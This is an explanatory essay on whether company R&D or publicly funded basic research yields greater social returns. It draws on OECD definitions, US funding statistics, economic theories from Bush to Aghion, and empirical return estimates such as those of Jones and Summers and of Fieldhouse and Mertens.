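# Does company research do more for society than publicly funded basic research?

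## What is being compared and what counts as social value

Research and development (R&D) is systematic work to gain new knowledge or to find new uses for existing knowledge. Companies and governments pay for most of it. Economists and politicians have long disagreed about whether company research or publicly funded basic research does society more good for the money. Some favour company research because companies have to produce something people want to buy. Others favour publicly funded basic research, most of it done in universities, because anyone can use the findings. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, made the classic case for public funding in 1945.

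GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, show why the comparison is hard to settle. Novo Nordisk, a Danish company, developed Ozempic, ran the trials and sells it. But *Public and Private R&D Are Complements—Not Substitutes*, a short analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces such drugs partly to basic research on the venom of a lizard, the Gila monster. Andrews and Shaffer also credit university research in *Growing Imbalance in U.S. R&D Spending Threatens Long-Term Innovation Leadership*, but they write for the Association of American Universities, whose members depend on federal grants, so they have a reason to emphasize its role. The link between the venom research and Ozempic is also less direct than it sounds, because the first approved drug of this type copied a hormone in the venom, while Ozempic is a modified version of a human hormone.

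If a company could not have made its drug without public research, and that research would not have led to a drug without the company, each side can claim the drug's whole value. The two claims then add up to twice what patients received. Comparing "public" and "company" research therefore requires clear definitions of both terms and an estimate of what would have happened without one or the other (the counterfactual).

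### Three kinds of research

Statisticians sort R&D by its purpose. Their standard definitions come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook for national statistical offices:

- **Basic research** is work done to understand something, with no particular application in view.
- **Applied research** is original investigation aimed at a specific practical goal.
- **Experimental development** is systematic work that uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes.

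In one of the manual's examples, a chemist who studies how a class of polymer-forming reactions behaves under various conditions is doing basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to give a polymer with particular mechanical properties is applied research. Scaling the process up from the laboratory and working out how to manufacture the polymer is experimental development. CSIS gives a similar example for AI, in which studying how computers can learn and understand language is basic research, work on speech recognition and translation is applied research, and developing a chatbot is experimental development.

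None of these definitions depends on who pays or where the work happens, so a company can do basic research and a university can do development. The OECD also divides basic research into two kinds. Pure basic research seeks knowledge for its own sake. Oriented basic research has no specific use in view either, but the people doing it expect it to help with recognised problems, such as saving energy. Much of the science in company laboratories probably belongs to this second kind, which may be why people argue so much over whether it is "really" basic.

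The three types of R&D do not always happen in order. Development work can raise new basic questions, and a basic result can lead straight to a product. Development in this sense also ends well before a product goes on sale. Market research, tooling up a factory and filing patents do not count as R&D, so dividing the value of a finished product by the R&D spending behind it leaves out some of the costs.

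### Who pays, who does the work, who owns the result

Research arrangements are more mixed than the usual terms suggest. People often say "public research" when they mean universities, and "private research" when they mean product development. The ownership column below follows American practice, where the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and small firms keep patents on federally funded inventions.

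| Arrangement | Who pays | Who does the work | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University grant | Government | University scientists | Nobody owns the published findings; the university can usually patent inventions |
| Government laboratory | Government | Government scientists | The government, which can license inventions to companies |
| Company working on a government grant | Government, sometimes with company money added | The company's staff | Usually the company, while the government keeps a right to use the invention |
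| Corporate laboratory | The parent company | The company's researchers | The company, through patents or secrecy, apart from what it publishes |
| DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | DeepMind's researchers | Alphabet, apart from what DeepMind publishes or gives away |

DeepMind is an AI laboratory in London that Google bought in 2014. Like other corporate laboratories, it is funded and owned by a company, but it differs from them in the type of research it does and in its academic habits. Its researchers won a share of a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind made most of it freely available. DeepMind and a university department therefore differ in payer, employer and owner, but may do much the same type of research. If a university department is instead compared with an ordinary company's R&D budget, the type of research differs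 too, so it is hard to know which difference produced the result.

Some arrangements do not fit in any row. The United States has 42 federally funded research centres that a company, university or nonprofit runs on the government's behalf, according to NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026). (NCSES is the federal agency that collects research statistics.)

Most publicly funded R&D in the United States is done outside universities. According to the spending series in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, universities did about 31% of federally funded R&D in 2024, government laboratories and federally funded centres did 43%, and companies did 19%. In 1960, companies did 63% and universities only 5%. So a study of "public R&D" that goes back to the Space Race largely covers work that companies did under government contracts.

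Most public R&D money also goes to work other than basic research. In fiscal 2024, 24% of the federal government's R&D commitments went to basic research and 49% to experimental development, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The Department of Defense accounted for half of the total commitments. NCSES (2026) put the department's share of R&D in the government's own facilities even higher, at 77% in fiscal 2025.

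### How much money is involved

Organisations in the United States carried out an estimated $993 billion of R&D in 2024. Companies paid for 75% of it and the federal government for 19%. World spending came to about $3.48 trillion. On the National Science Board's internationally comparable figures, China ($1.028 trillion) had just passed the United States ($1.009 trillion). Science|Business, a news outlet on research policy, reported that Amazon alone spent more on R&D in 2020 than the German government did.

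Most American R&D money goes to experimental development. NCSES estimates that in 2024 the country spent $668 billion on experimental development, $180 billion on applied research and $145 billion on basic research. Science|Business quotes figures for 2021, when companies funded 35.9% of basic research and 87.6% of experimental development. The newest figures are similar. The National Science Board puts the company share of basic research at 34% for 2024, against 40% for the federal government. NCSES's *U.S. experimental development expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector* shows that companies funded $556 billion of the $631 billion spent on development in 2023, or 88.1%.

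Companies funded about 35% of US basic research in 2023, up from 21% in 2012, while the federal share fell from 52% to 41%, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2025). Federal spending on basic research rose after inflation over those years, but company spending rose faster. Basic research made up only about 6% of the R&D that companies carried out in 2023, but the total was so large that 6% was still a lot of money.

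This seems to conflict with the view of Richard Jones, a physicist and innovation scholar at the University of Manchester, who told Science|Business that companies do much less basic science than they did a few decades ago. They could both be right, because company basic research could have fallen before 2012 and risen since. The statistics are also less certain than they appear. NCSES asks about the type of research that federal money pays for, but it estimates the split for other funders with a model. In the 2023 survey, some companies removed spending that had never met the definition of R&D, which noticeably lowered the national total. The fall from 35.9% to 34% is too small to support a conclusion.

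Universities spent $118 billion on R&D in fiscal 2024, 63% of it on basic research. The federal government paid for 55% of that total, the universities themselves for 26% and companies for 5%. Almost all company research money (99%) stays inside companies.

### Private return, social return and productivity

The private return on research is the gain to whoever paid for it. The social return is the gain to everyone, including the payer, measured against the cost. A spillover is a benefit to people or firms who did not pay for the research.

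Suppose a company spends $10 million on research and earns an extra $12 million as a result. Its private return is 20%. Rivals who learn from the work, and customers who value the product at more than its price, gain another $8 million. That $8 million is the spillover, and the social return is 100% because the research cost $10 million and produced $20 million of benefit. If $3 million of the company's earnings came from taking sales from a competitor, society's gain is $3 million smaller. A company looks at the private return when deciding whether to do the research, but a government ought to look at the social return.

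Nobody can follow every spillover from person to person, so economists who study whole economies usually look for them in total factor productivity: output that the amount of labour and capital used cannot explain. In the common textbook form,

A = Y / (K^α × L^(1−α))

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income and A is total factor productivity. If output grows by 3% in a year while the weighted total of labour and capital grows by 2%, productivity has grown by about 1%. From 2017 to 2024 it rose 8% in American business outside farming and 13% in the information industry, by the National Science Board's figures.

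Research is one cause of that growth. But A is whatever remains after subtracting the inputs, so it also reflects better management, busier factories and measurement error. The effect of basic research is especially hard to detect in A because the benefits may arrive decades after the spending.

### What the measures miss

Productivity statistics miss some of the social value of research, as two of CSIS's examples of basic research show. Studies of how flies reproduce led to a way of controlling the screwworm, a livestock parasite, which saves American ranchers about $200 million a year. Studies of frog skin led to oral rehydration therapy, a cheap treatment for dehydration that CSIS credits with preventing more than 50 million deaths. The ranchers' savings should in principle appear in farm productivity, but most of the value of the lives saved does not appear in any productivity statistic.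 The American business productivity series also excludes government and nonprofit institutions, so it does not capture better surgery at a nonprofit hospital.

Patent counts understate both open science and secret company research, by unknown amounts. Businesses received 85% of the patents that went to American applicants in 2024, but that share partly reflects who chooses to apply. Some discoveries, such as general relativity, can't be patented. Companies also keep many results as trade secrets, which Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, described to Science|Business as "dark matter".

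Publications and citations tilt the other way, toward academic research, because academics need them for their careers and companies mostly do not. Raw counts have also become less trustworthy. The National Science Board warns about paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fraudulent articles, whose reported output doubles every year and a half. It therefore also tracks the most-cited 1% of articles. That is a better guide to scientific influence, but citations still show only that other researchers used the work, not whether it helped patients or bus passengers.

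Knowledge can also have value even if it has no use. Most people would value knowing how old the universe is, but no one has a good way to put that into a rate of return. *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* (Mohsin, 2026), a research agenda from the Federation of American Scientists, lists such value among the things evaluators acknowledge in principle but rarely measure, along with environmental effects and who gains.

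There is some evidence on who gains from R&D. When Britain's science ministry asked whether R&D has a real social impact, the Innovation Growth Lab, a research and policy group, asked its network and received 32 papers. *Unpacking the social impact of R&D investments* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2026) reports that children from rich families are much more likely to become inventors than equally talented children from poor ones, and that firms and workers often share the profits from patents unevenly. Most studies in the field still measure wages, firm growth and patents, and researchers have no agreed way to measure wellbeing.

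Mohsin concludes that the usual measures understate what public research produces. That seems likely for benefits, but the measures also leave out harm. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. For decades, sales of leaded petrol counted as output, with no deduction for the damage to children who breathed the lead. Company research also has unmeasured benefits, most obviously the health of people who take its drugs. Filling these gaps could therefore shrink or increase a measured advantage for either side.

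### The value of the next dollar

Even with a perfect measure of past benefits, a government would not know what to fund. Budget decisions almost always depend on the marginal value of research spending, which is how much more benefit one more dollar would bring, rather than on the average value per dollar. If B(R) is the total benefit from spending R dollars on research, the average value is B(R)/R and the marginal value is the slope of B at R.

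The average return on research spending can be much higher than the return on additional spending. Suppose a funder backs ten projects at $1 million each, and one produces $100 million of benefit while the other nine produce nothing. The average return is $10 per dollar. If the funder is good at picking projects, it rejected the eleventh for a reason, and funding that project may bring very little. But if nobody can tell in advance which projects will succeed, the eleventh was as good a bet as the first ten, and the marginal return is close to the average. The marginal return also depends on whether there are idle scientists to hire, because otherwise extra money may mostly raise salaries.

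A list of famous successes does not even show the average social value of research, because it leaves out the cost of the projects that failed. This applies to publicly funded research on Gila monsters and frogs as well as to company inventions.

The counterfactual also matters here, because a public dollar may lead companies to spend more of their own on research (crowding in) or may replace money they would have spent anyway (crowding out). Mohsin writes that evaluators rarely, if ever, examine rigorously enough what would have happened without a given funding decision.

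Real decisions are marginal in this way, because Congress chooses how much public science to fund rather than whether to fund any. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts the White House request for fiscal 2026 at about $181.4 billion of federal R&D, 6% less than the year before. *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that the fiscal 2027 request would cut R&D outside defence by 4% and raise defence R&D by nearly 80%.

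The choice between public and company research is usually marginal too, and it is often a decision about tax. Governments usually support company research through tax credits for R&D, rather than buying it directly with money they might have given to universities. Britain's credits cost £7.6 billion in 2023–24. Jones, the Northwestern economist, told Science|Business that moving a dollar from such a credit to public science "might be a better investment", though he would prefer to see more of both. Testing this means comparing the extra science the grant pays for with only the company research that happens because of the credit. Research that companies would have done anyway may be very valuable, but it is not a benefit of the credit.

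## Why profit might underfund science, and why it might still serve society better

Suppose a research project costs 100. The company that pays for it would earn 80, and society as a whole, including that company, would gain 300. The social return is 200%, but the private return is −20%, so a company motivated only by profit won't start the project. The economic case for public funding is that much basic research has returns like these. People who favour company research either doubt that, or doubt that governments are good at choosing such projects and getting them finished.

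### The case for public funding

Bush made the case in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report to the president reprinted by the National Science Foundation (NSF, 2023), the federal agency that grew out of his proposals. He called basic research "scientific capital", a stock of knowledge that later products draw on. He wrote that nobody could predict which investigations would pay off, but that some certainly would. He trusted companies to turn new knowledge into products, but he thought basic research was "essentially noncommercial in nature" and that industrial laboratories could rarely match the freedom universities gave scientists.

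Bush did not want public research to replace company research, and he asked for clearer tax deductions for company R&D. Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, describe his plan as a division of labour in which government pays for research in the public interest, universities protect scientists' freedom, and companies turn the results into products.

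Bush's evidence that the country had too little basic research was fairly thin. Between 1930 and 1940, spending on industrial research rose from $116 million to $240 million, while spending on university research rose only from $20 million to $31 million. Industrial research, most of it applied, was growing faster, but that doesn't prove there was too little basic research. Bush also acknowledged that American industry had done well in the nineteenth century by building on European discoveries. Countries can free-ride on each other's science just as companies can. He answered that the United States could no longer count on "ravaged Europe" for new discoveries.

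### Why the payer keeps so little

Two economists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, explained why a company might earn only 80 from research worth 300. One of them, Richard Nelson, pointed out in 1959 that nobody can predict which inventions a basic finding will help, and that many of them will lie outside the business of the company that paid for the research. A company with many product lines has a better chance of using what it finds but will still miss a lot.

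In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Using the information in a product reveals part of it to rivals, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Economists use the term "appropriability" for the share of the gains that the funder can keep, which is usually low for information.

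Patents let discoverers collect only part of the value of their work. Arrow imagines tests that show a certain metal resists heat. To give the discoverer the full value, the law would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason, inventors who test related metals because of the result, and everyone who benefits from those inventors' tests. No patent office could administer such fees. The problem is worst for basic research, because only other researchers use it directly.

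Even a perfect patent would keep some people from using the result. Once information exists, letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, so the best price for society is zero, but at that price nobody earns anything by producing it. Suppose a stronger patent raised the company's earnings in the opening example from 80 to 120. The project, which costs 100, would go ahead, but some people who would have used a free result wouldn't pay for a licence, so the total benefit might fall from 300 to 220. Society would then gain 120 after costs, compared with 200 if the government had paid for the research and published the result.

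Arrow's other reason was risk. Research often fails, and nobody will insure a company against that failure, because an insured company would have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but he thought this only partly solved the problem. He concluded that government, or another body not run for profit, would have to finance part of the nation's research.

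### The case for company research

Arrow also saw that public funding creates problems. Without profits to guide it, a government has to decide how much to spend and how to get good work for the money. In a comment on his paper, Charles Hitch, another RAND economist, described how the American military bought aircraft before the Second World War. Companies built prototypes with their own money, the Army Air Corps flew them, and the winner got a production contract while the losers lost what they had spent. Later the Air Force chose between drawings and paid the winner's development costs plus a fee. Hitch wrote that companies promised too much and that the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposals.

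Companies did the work under both systems, so Hitch's example is about who loses money when a project fails. It also concerns development, where a test flight can show which design is better. There is no equivalent test for a new theory of semiconductors. Hitch acknowledged that the old system had ended because a new aircraft or missile could cost up to $2 billion to develop, which no aircraft company could risk.

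Still, a company that keeps making things nobody wants eventually runs out of money, whereas a public programme can last as long as its funders believe in it. Companies also hear from customers about what breaks and what costs too much. Nelson's *The Economics of Invention* (1959), a survey of earlier research, emphasizes that the prospect of profit strongly motivates invention. But profit directs research only toward people who can pay, so a disease that mainly affects poor people offers a small market however many it kills. Harmful products can also sell well, as leaded petrol did for decades.

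Owning the rights to a discovery gives a company a reason to turn it into a product. Suppose a university publishes the structure of a promising drug without patenting it. Somebody still has to pay for trials, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and if they succeed, any rival can sell the same drug. A company may therefore refuse to run the trials unless it has a patent or some other protection. This was much of the reasoning behind the Bayh-Dole Act.

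The same patent can do harm if it covers something other researchers need. *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006) describes a patent on an antibody that picks out stem cells by binding to a molecule on their surface. The patent also claimed other antibodies that recognise the molecule, so in effect it gave the owner control of the molecule itself. Nelson had assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent basic findings like this, and later wrote that he had been wrong. He still thought such patents slow progress, because technology advances fastest when many people try competing ideas.

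### Would science survive without the state?

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, thinks the historical record undermines the case for public funding. In a 1996 book he argued that countries spend more on research as they get richer, whoever pays, and that public funding reduces private spending by more than the government contributes. He compared Japan, where the government paid for little civilian research, with Britain, where it paid for a lot. Japan spent a larger share of its income on civilian R&D and had more competitive high-tech companies. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of public funding's effect.

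Kealey and Ricketts (2020) argue in *Innovative Economic Growth*, a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute, that Britain and then the United States became the richest industrial countries while leaving science to the market, and that France and the German states funded research systematically without catching up. Bush's figures complicate the American part of this claim. By his count, research within the government cost $69 million in 1940, about a fifth of the national total and more than twice what universities spent. He also praised the government's long support for research in agricultural colleges. Most government research was applied, though, so Kealey and Ricketts's claim is stronger for basic science, which relied heavily on endowments and private gifts.

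Kealey and Ricketts also offer a theory of why companies would share research without state help. Much scientific knowledge is tacit, so people can use other researchers' work only if they do research themselves. A company that contributes nothing therefore gains little. If ten researchers each produce one idea and share it, each can choose from 120 combinations of three ideas after producing only one. Kealey and Ricketts call this kind of research a "contribution good". They cite a survey in which 10 of 11 American steel companies regularly exchanged proprietary information.

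The steel example is convincing for steelmakers, who all have know-how to trade, but it is harder to see what a steelmaker would offer a mathematician in return for a theorem. Kealey and Ricketts accept that markets will neglect some research, such as work on rare diseases or the harms of tobacco, and that their theory does not prove markets produce the best amount of growth. The theory may explain why some science would exist without the state, but there could still be too little of it.

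In *A Science Funding Contrarian*, his 1997 review of Kealey's book for Issues in Science and Technology, Nelson agreed that government attempts to develop particular civilian technologies had mostly been expensive failures. But he pointed to the enormous benefits of public research in American agriculture, and to drug companies' reliance on publicly funded biology. He also argued that society loses when a company keeps basic knowledge to itself, even if the company was willing to pay for the research.

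### Why companies pay for basic research anyway

Companies paid for about a third of American basic research in 2024, which is hard to explain if they can wait for others to do it. Nelson wrote in 1959 that the fact that companies do any basic research "is itself evidence that we should increase our expenditure on basic research". There is a logic to this, although Kealey and Ricketts quote it as an example of theory gone wrong. A profit-seeking company expands its research until the last dollar earns no more than it would elsewhere. If society gains more from that dollar than the company does, a little more of the same research would be worth funding. Nelson attached conditions, including that nonprofit laboratories could do the work just as cheaply.

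Other economists studied how companies benefit from doing basic research. Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1990 that a company needs people who already know a field to find, judge and apply the science published in it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had made a similar argument in 1989 about R&D in general, which they said builds a company's ability to use outside knowledge, or its "absorptive capacity". The idea fits some of the earliest company laboratories. In the late nineteenth century, railways and other companies that relied on outside inventions set up laboratories to check the quality of what they bought, such as steel for rails.

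This can change the result in the opening example. If the company's scientists also learned enough from the project for the company to earn another 30 from other people's discoveries, it would earn 110 in total and start work. But it can earn the extra 30 only if there are outside discoveries to use. On this view, public research can lead companies to do more of their own, the opposite of what Kealey expects.

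Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2017), in *Back to Basics*, review several other explanations. Companies may let scientists publish in order to recruit them, or to impress regulators, customers and investors. They may also use the research in their own inventions. A company that publishes mainly to build a reputation should welcome others using its work, while one that does research mainly for its own products should be discouraged when rivals use it. Arora and colleagues did find that companies publish less when close rivals use their research.

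### Freedom in universities, focus in companies

None of this explains why universities should do the research that governments pay for. In the opening example, a subsidy of 21 would be enough to get the company to do the research, because it would then receive 101 for a project that costs 100. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, give a reason to use universities that does not depend on spillovers.

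In one model, a product has to pass through a series of stages and is worth nothing unless every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which may move the project forward, or an alternative that won't. Nobody knows beforehand which one she will find more interesting. A university lets her choose, while a company makes her take the practical approach and has to pay her more to make up for the lost freedom.

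Let p be the chance that the practical approach works, V the value of success, and α the chance that the scientist would choose that approach anyway. R is the academic wage, and z is the extra pay she would want if she knew she would have to do the work she likes less. The expected gains from a stage are:

University: αpV − R

Company: pV − R − (1 − α)z

The company does better when pV is greater than z. At the last stage, V is the value of the finished product, so keeping everyone focused is worth the higher wage. At an early stage, V is only the value of reaching the next stage, which may be small because much can still go wrong.

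As an example, suppose a three-stage project has a finished product worth 400, with p and α at one half, R at 10 and z at 40. At each stage, a university pays 10 for a 25% chance of success, while a company pays 30 for a 50% chance. The calculation works backwards from the last stage. The value of reaching each stage is the university's result or the company's, whichever is higher.

| Stage | Value of success | Gain if a university does it | Gain if a company does it |
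|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last) | 400 | 90 | 170 |
| 2 | 170 | 32.5 | 55 |
| 1 (first) | 55 | 3.75 | −2.5 |

A company that had to do all three stages would expect to lose money, so it would never start. If a university does the first stage and a company does the rest, the project is worth doing.

The wage gap in this example seems much larger than real ones. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of job offers to new biology PhDs that found a gap of roughly 20–30%. Under the model's assumptions, if companies pay 25% more, universities can take on earlier stages than companies only if academics would choose the practical approach more than 80% of the time, which is a demanding condition. Aghion and colleagues argue that the true gap is larger than the measured one, which leaves out scientists who would never take a company job and the cost of the managers who direct those who do.

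They also consider what happens when scientists' wandering opens up a new line of research. A company may ignore a promising basic question because the extra wages make it unprofitable, while some academics will work on it out of interest. Handing a project to a company too early can therefore close off other discoveries. It can also slow the original project. In one example, an eight-stage project has a 7.8% chance of success under the best plan, which keeps the first three stages in universities. If a company takes over after the first stage, it hires too few scientists and the chance falls to 4.4%. But the example sets academic wages at zero, which favours universities.

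The model also leaves out differences in resources. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, argues that companies restrict what researchers can work on but can give them data, computing power and engineers that universities lack. Even early research might go better in a company if it depends heavily on those resources and the company cares about the same question as the scientists.

### Too much research, and too little that disrupts

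Companies can do too much research as well as too little, because a patent rewards whoever invents something first. Suppose an invention is worth 100 to society and the same to the company that patents it. Each laboratory that tries spends 20 and has an independent 50% chance of success. If several succeed, each is equally likely to get the patent.

With two laboratories, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, so the expected gain to society is 75, at a cost of 40. A third laboratory raises the chance to 87.5%, which adds 12.5 to the expected gain and 20 to the cost. But the third laboratory expects to earn about 29, mostly by winning a patent that one of the others would have won. Since that is more than its cost of 20, it joins, and so does a fourth. Society's expected net gain falls from 35 with two laboratories to about 14 with four.

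Spillovers reduce the problem of too many laboratories racing for the same patent. If the invention were worth 300 to society and still 100 to the patent holder, three laboratories would be the best number, and four would be only slightly too many. Laboratories may also try different methods, and Arrow thought a wide variety of studies was important when a line of research begins. Academics race too, since the first to publish gets most of the credit.

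Companies can also earn money from research by taking customers from each other. Suppose a company spends 100 on a drug much like an existing one and earns 150, a private return of 50%, but 120 of that comes from its rival's sales. If patients get nothing extra, society has gained only 30 for the 100 spent, a social return of −70%. The social return is higher if the new drug suits some patients who could not take the old one, or if competition lowers the price.

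Theory alone can't settle whether companies would do enough research without public funding. They may do too little because some of the benefits go to others (spillovers), or too much because some of their profits come at rivals' expense (business stealing). The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public R&D funding but concludes from the evidence that there would be too little research overall without it.

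A company may do too much research on near-copies and still avoid inventions that would replace its own products. Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from such an invention than a newcomer would. Suppose the monopolist earns 50 from its current product and would earn 70 from a better one that costs 40 to develop. Switching would add only 20 to its earnings, which is less than the development cost, so it doesn't switch. A newcomer with no existing product would gain the full 70 and develop it. Arrow assumed that the monopolist was safe from competition. If it expects a newcomer to launch the better product anyway, it expects to lose the 50 whatever it does, so it has a much stronger reason to invent.

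Even the newcomer may have too little incentive to attempt a radical invention. In Arrow's model, an inventor who licenses an invention that cuts costs slightly to a competitive industry can collect the entire benefit, because the price to customers stays the same. If the invention cuts costs greatly, the inventor earns most by letting the price fall, so customers get part of the benefit. Inventors can therefore keep the smallest share of the benefit from the inventions that are most valuable to society.

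### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories could be true at once, in different industries or at different stages of research. But they lead to different expectations about the evidence:

- If Bush, Nelson and Arrow are right, the social return on research should be well above the private return, especially for basic research. Public research should also raise productivity in companies that did not pay for it.
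- If Kealey is right, public funding should displace at least as much private research as it pays for, and companies and donors should make up for cuts.
- If Rosenberg, Cohen and Levinthal are right, companies with their own scientists should gain the most from public research, and more outside science should lead them to do more research themselves.
- If Aghion and colleagues are right, scientists should accept lower pay for freedom and companies should concentrate on the later stages. A discovery that a company controls early on should lead to fewer new lines of research than the same discovery in a university.
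- If Yue is right, company involvement should help science most where data, computing power and engineers are scarce elsewhere, while moving researchers toward topics the company cares about.
- If the market test and ownership work as their supporters expect, companies should drop failing projects sooner than public funders do and get more of the promising ones to users.
- If patent races and business stealing are common, one company's research should reduce its rivals' sales or profits, and the social return may fall below the private return.
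- If Arrow is right about monopolists, established companies should be more likely than newcomers to delay or shelve inventions that threaten their existing products.

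## Studies of whole economies

If Nelson and Arrow were right, much of the benefit of research goes to people who did not pay for it. One way to measure that benefit is to study a whole economy. Failed projects then count as costs, sales that one company takes from another cancel out, and a university discovery that ends up in a company's product still adds to national output. But each country has only one history, so it is hard to tell what research caused from what would have happened anyway.

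### The return on all research

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers work out the return on all American research from a few national statistics. They imagine that the country stops all R&D for one year and then resumes the same projects. It would save a year of research spending but reach every later level of productivity a year late.

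Let x be research spending per person, y income per person, g the yearly growth rate of income, and r the discount rate (how much less a dollar is worth if it arrives a year later). The pause saves x. Being a year behind costs a fraction g of income in every later year, which is gy at today's income. Losing gy every year for ever is equivalent to losing gy/r today. So the benefit of each dollar of research is

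(gy/r) / x = (g/r) / (x/y)

As income grows, the later losses get larger, but research budgets grow too, so delaying them by a year saves more. The losses and savings grow in the same proportion, so the formula still holds.

American income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year over the long run, while the country has spent about 2.7% of GDP on R&D. With a discount rate of 5%, the formula gives (0.018/0.05)/0.027, or $13.30 of benefit per dollar. Spending $2.70 of every $100 of income once adds $1.80 every year afterwards, a return of 67% a year.

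That figure assumes that research pays off immediately and that R&D alone causes all the growth. Jones and Summers also try less generous assumptions:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate benefits, with R&D as the only cost | $13.30 | 67% |
| Benefits begin after 6.5 years | $9.60 | 20% |
| Benefits begin after 20 years | $4.90 | 11% |
| New ideas also require companies' net investment in buildings and equipment | $5.30 | 27% |
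| New ideas require all the extra capital per person that comes with growth | $4.00 | 20% |

The 6.5 years is an average of about three years for development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research. Some growth comes from workers getting better at their jobs or from foreign discoveries, and crediting that growth to American R&D overstates the return. On the other hand, GDP leaves out most of the value of longer lives, which understates the return. The return on research as a whole is probably still high, but it is an average, and the next dollar could earn less.

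The formula can't show whether public or company research produced the 67% return, because x is the sum of the two. Since 1947 companies have paid for about 54% of American R&D and government for about 46%. With those shares, the average would be 67% if company research returned 55% and public research 81%, but also if company research returned 80% and public research 52%. The economist Matt Clancy makes the same criticism in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, although he finds the thought experiment compelling. As with the GLP-1 drugs, there may be no correct way to divide the gain from a project that needed both kinds of research.

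### Following changes in the federal budget

To measure the return on public research alone, economists need changes in public funding that were unrelated to where the economy was already heading. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Andrew Fieldhouse of Texas A&M University and Karel Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas looked for such changes in the research budgets of five US agencies from 1947 to 2019: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the NSF.

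They found 257 large changes, meaning a rise of at least 5% after inflation or a fall of at least 2.5%. For each one, they read budget documents, speeches, congressional reports and newspapers to work out why Congress had acted. They set aside 46 changes that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as the extra medical research money in the 2009 stimulus. Congress made most of the others for long-term reasons, such as catching up with the Soviet Union after it launched Sputnik or pursuing President Nixon's "war on cancer".

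Fieldhouse and Mertens then tracked productivity for 15 years after each change. They dated each change from when Congress approved the money, because companies can see the spending coming. They also controlled for earlier productivity, existing research and share prices, among other things. They included share prices because investors and Congress may notice a promising technology at about the same time, and that technology might have raised productivity without public money.

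After an increase in government funding for nondefence R&D, business productivity hardly changed for several years and then rose slowly. If the increase was large enough to raise the government's stock of R&D by 1%, productivity was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. The stock is past R&D spending, reduced by about 16% a year as the knowledge ages. Part of the gain seems to have come from roads, schools and other public works, which also expanded after research budgets rose. Without the estimated effect of these public works, the gain is about 0.11%.

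The government's R&D stock has averaged about 6% of GDP, so raising it by 1% costs about 0.06% of GDP. If that adds 0.11% to output each year, the return is roughly 180%. Fieldhouse and Mertens prefer their direct estimate of 171%, and their reliable estimates run from 140% to 210%. At 171%, an extra dollar in the stock raises output by $1.71 a year, as long as new spending replaces the part that depreciates.

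They could not reliably measure a return for defence research. The figure for defence ranged from −0.13 to 0.20 depending on the method, compared with 0.11 for nondefence research, and the margins of error were so wide that even its sign was unclear. Defence research may still benefit the economy, since its effects could take more than 15 years to appear and secrecy may delay them. But 86% of federal defence R&D from 1956 to 2020 went to development, much of it on weapons, so it would be surprising if the spillovers were as large as those from medical research.

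Company R&D rose slightly after increases in nondefence funding, which is the opposite of what Kealey would expect.

The range of 140% to 210% covers different methods and understates the uncertainty. NASA received most of the extra nondefence money. Without NASA, the direct estimate is still about 160%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 401%. The evidence is also much weaker without the late 1950s and early 1960s, so the result depends heavily on the space race. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a range of 150% to 300%.

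### Which figures can be compared

Science|Business compared the 140% to 210% returns with returns of 30% to 70% for company research, and attributed the comparison to Fieldhouse. But Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) write in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* that their estimates "broadly align" with earlier ones for company research and for research as a whole. Both statements can be true because the figures cover different kinds of research and count benefits to different groups.

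Many of the lower figures for company research leave out part of the social return. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a survey in which studies of firms and industries typically found returns of 20% to 30%, but such studies can capture only some of the spillovers. The figure near 70% at the top of the press range may be Jones and Summers's 67%, which covers public research as well and so isn't the return on company research alone.

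The closest counterpart to the 171% is a 55% social return on company research. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated this return in 2013 from a panel of American firms, using changes in state and federal tax credits. Their estimate probably leaves out some benefits to people outside the panel, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens look at productivity across the whole business sector.

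| Estimate | Research it covers | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen | US company R&D | 55% |
| Jones and Summers | All US R&D | 67% |
| Implied by the two figures above | All US government R&D, including defence | 81% |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | US government R&D outside defence | 140–210% |

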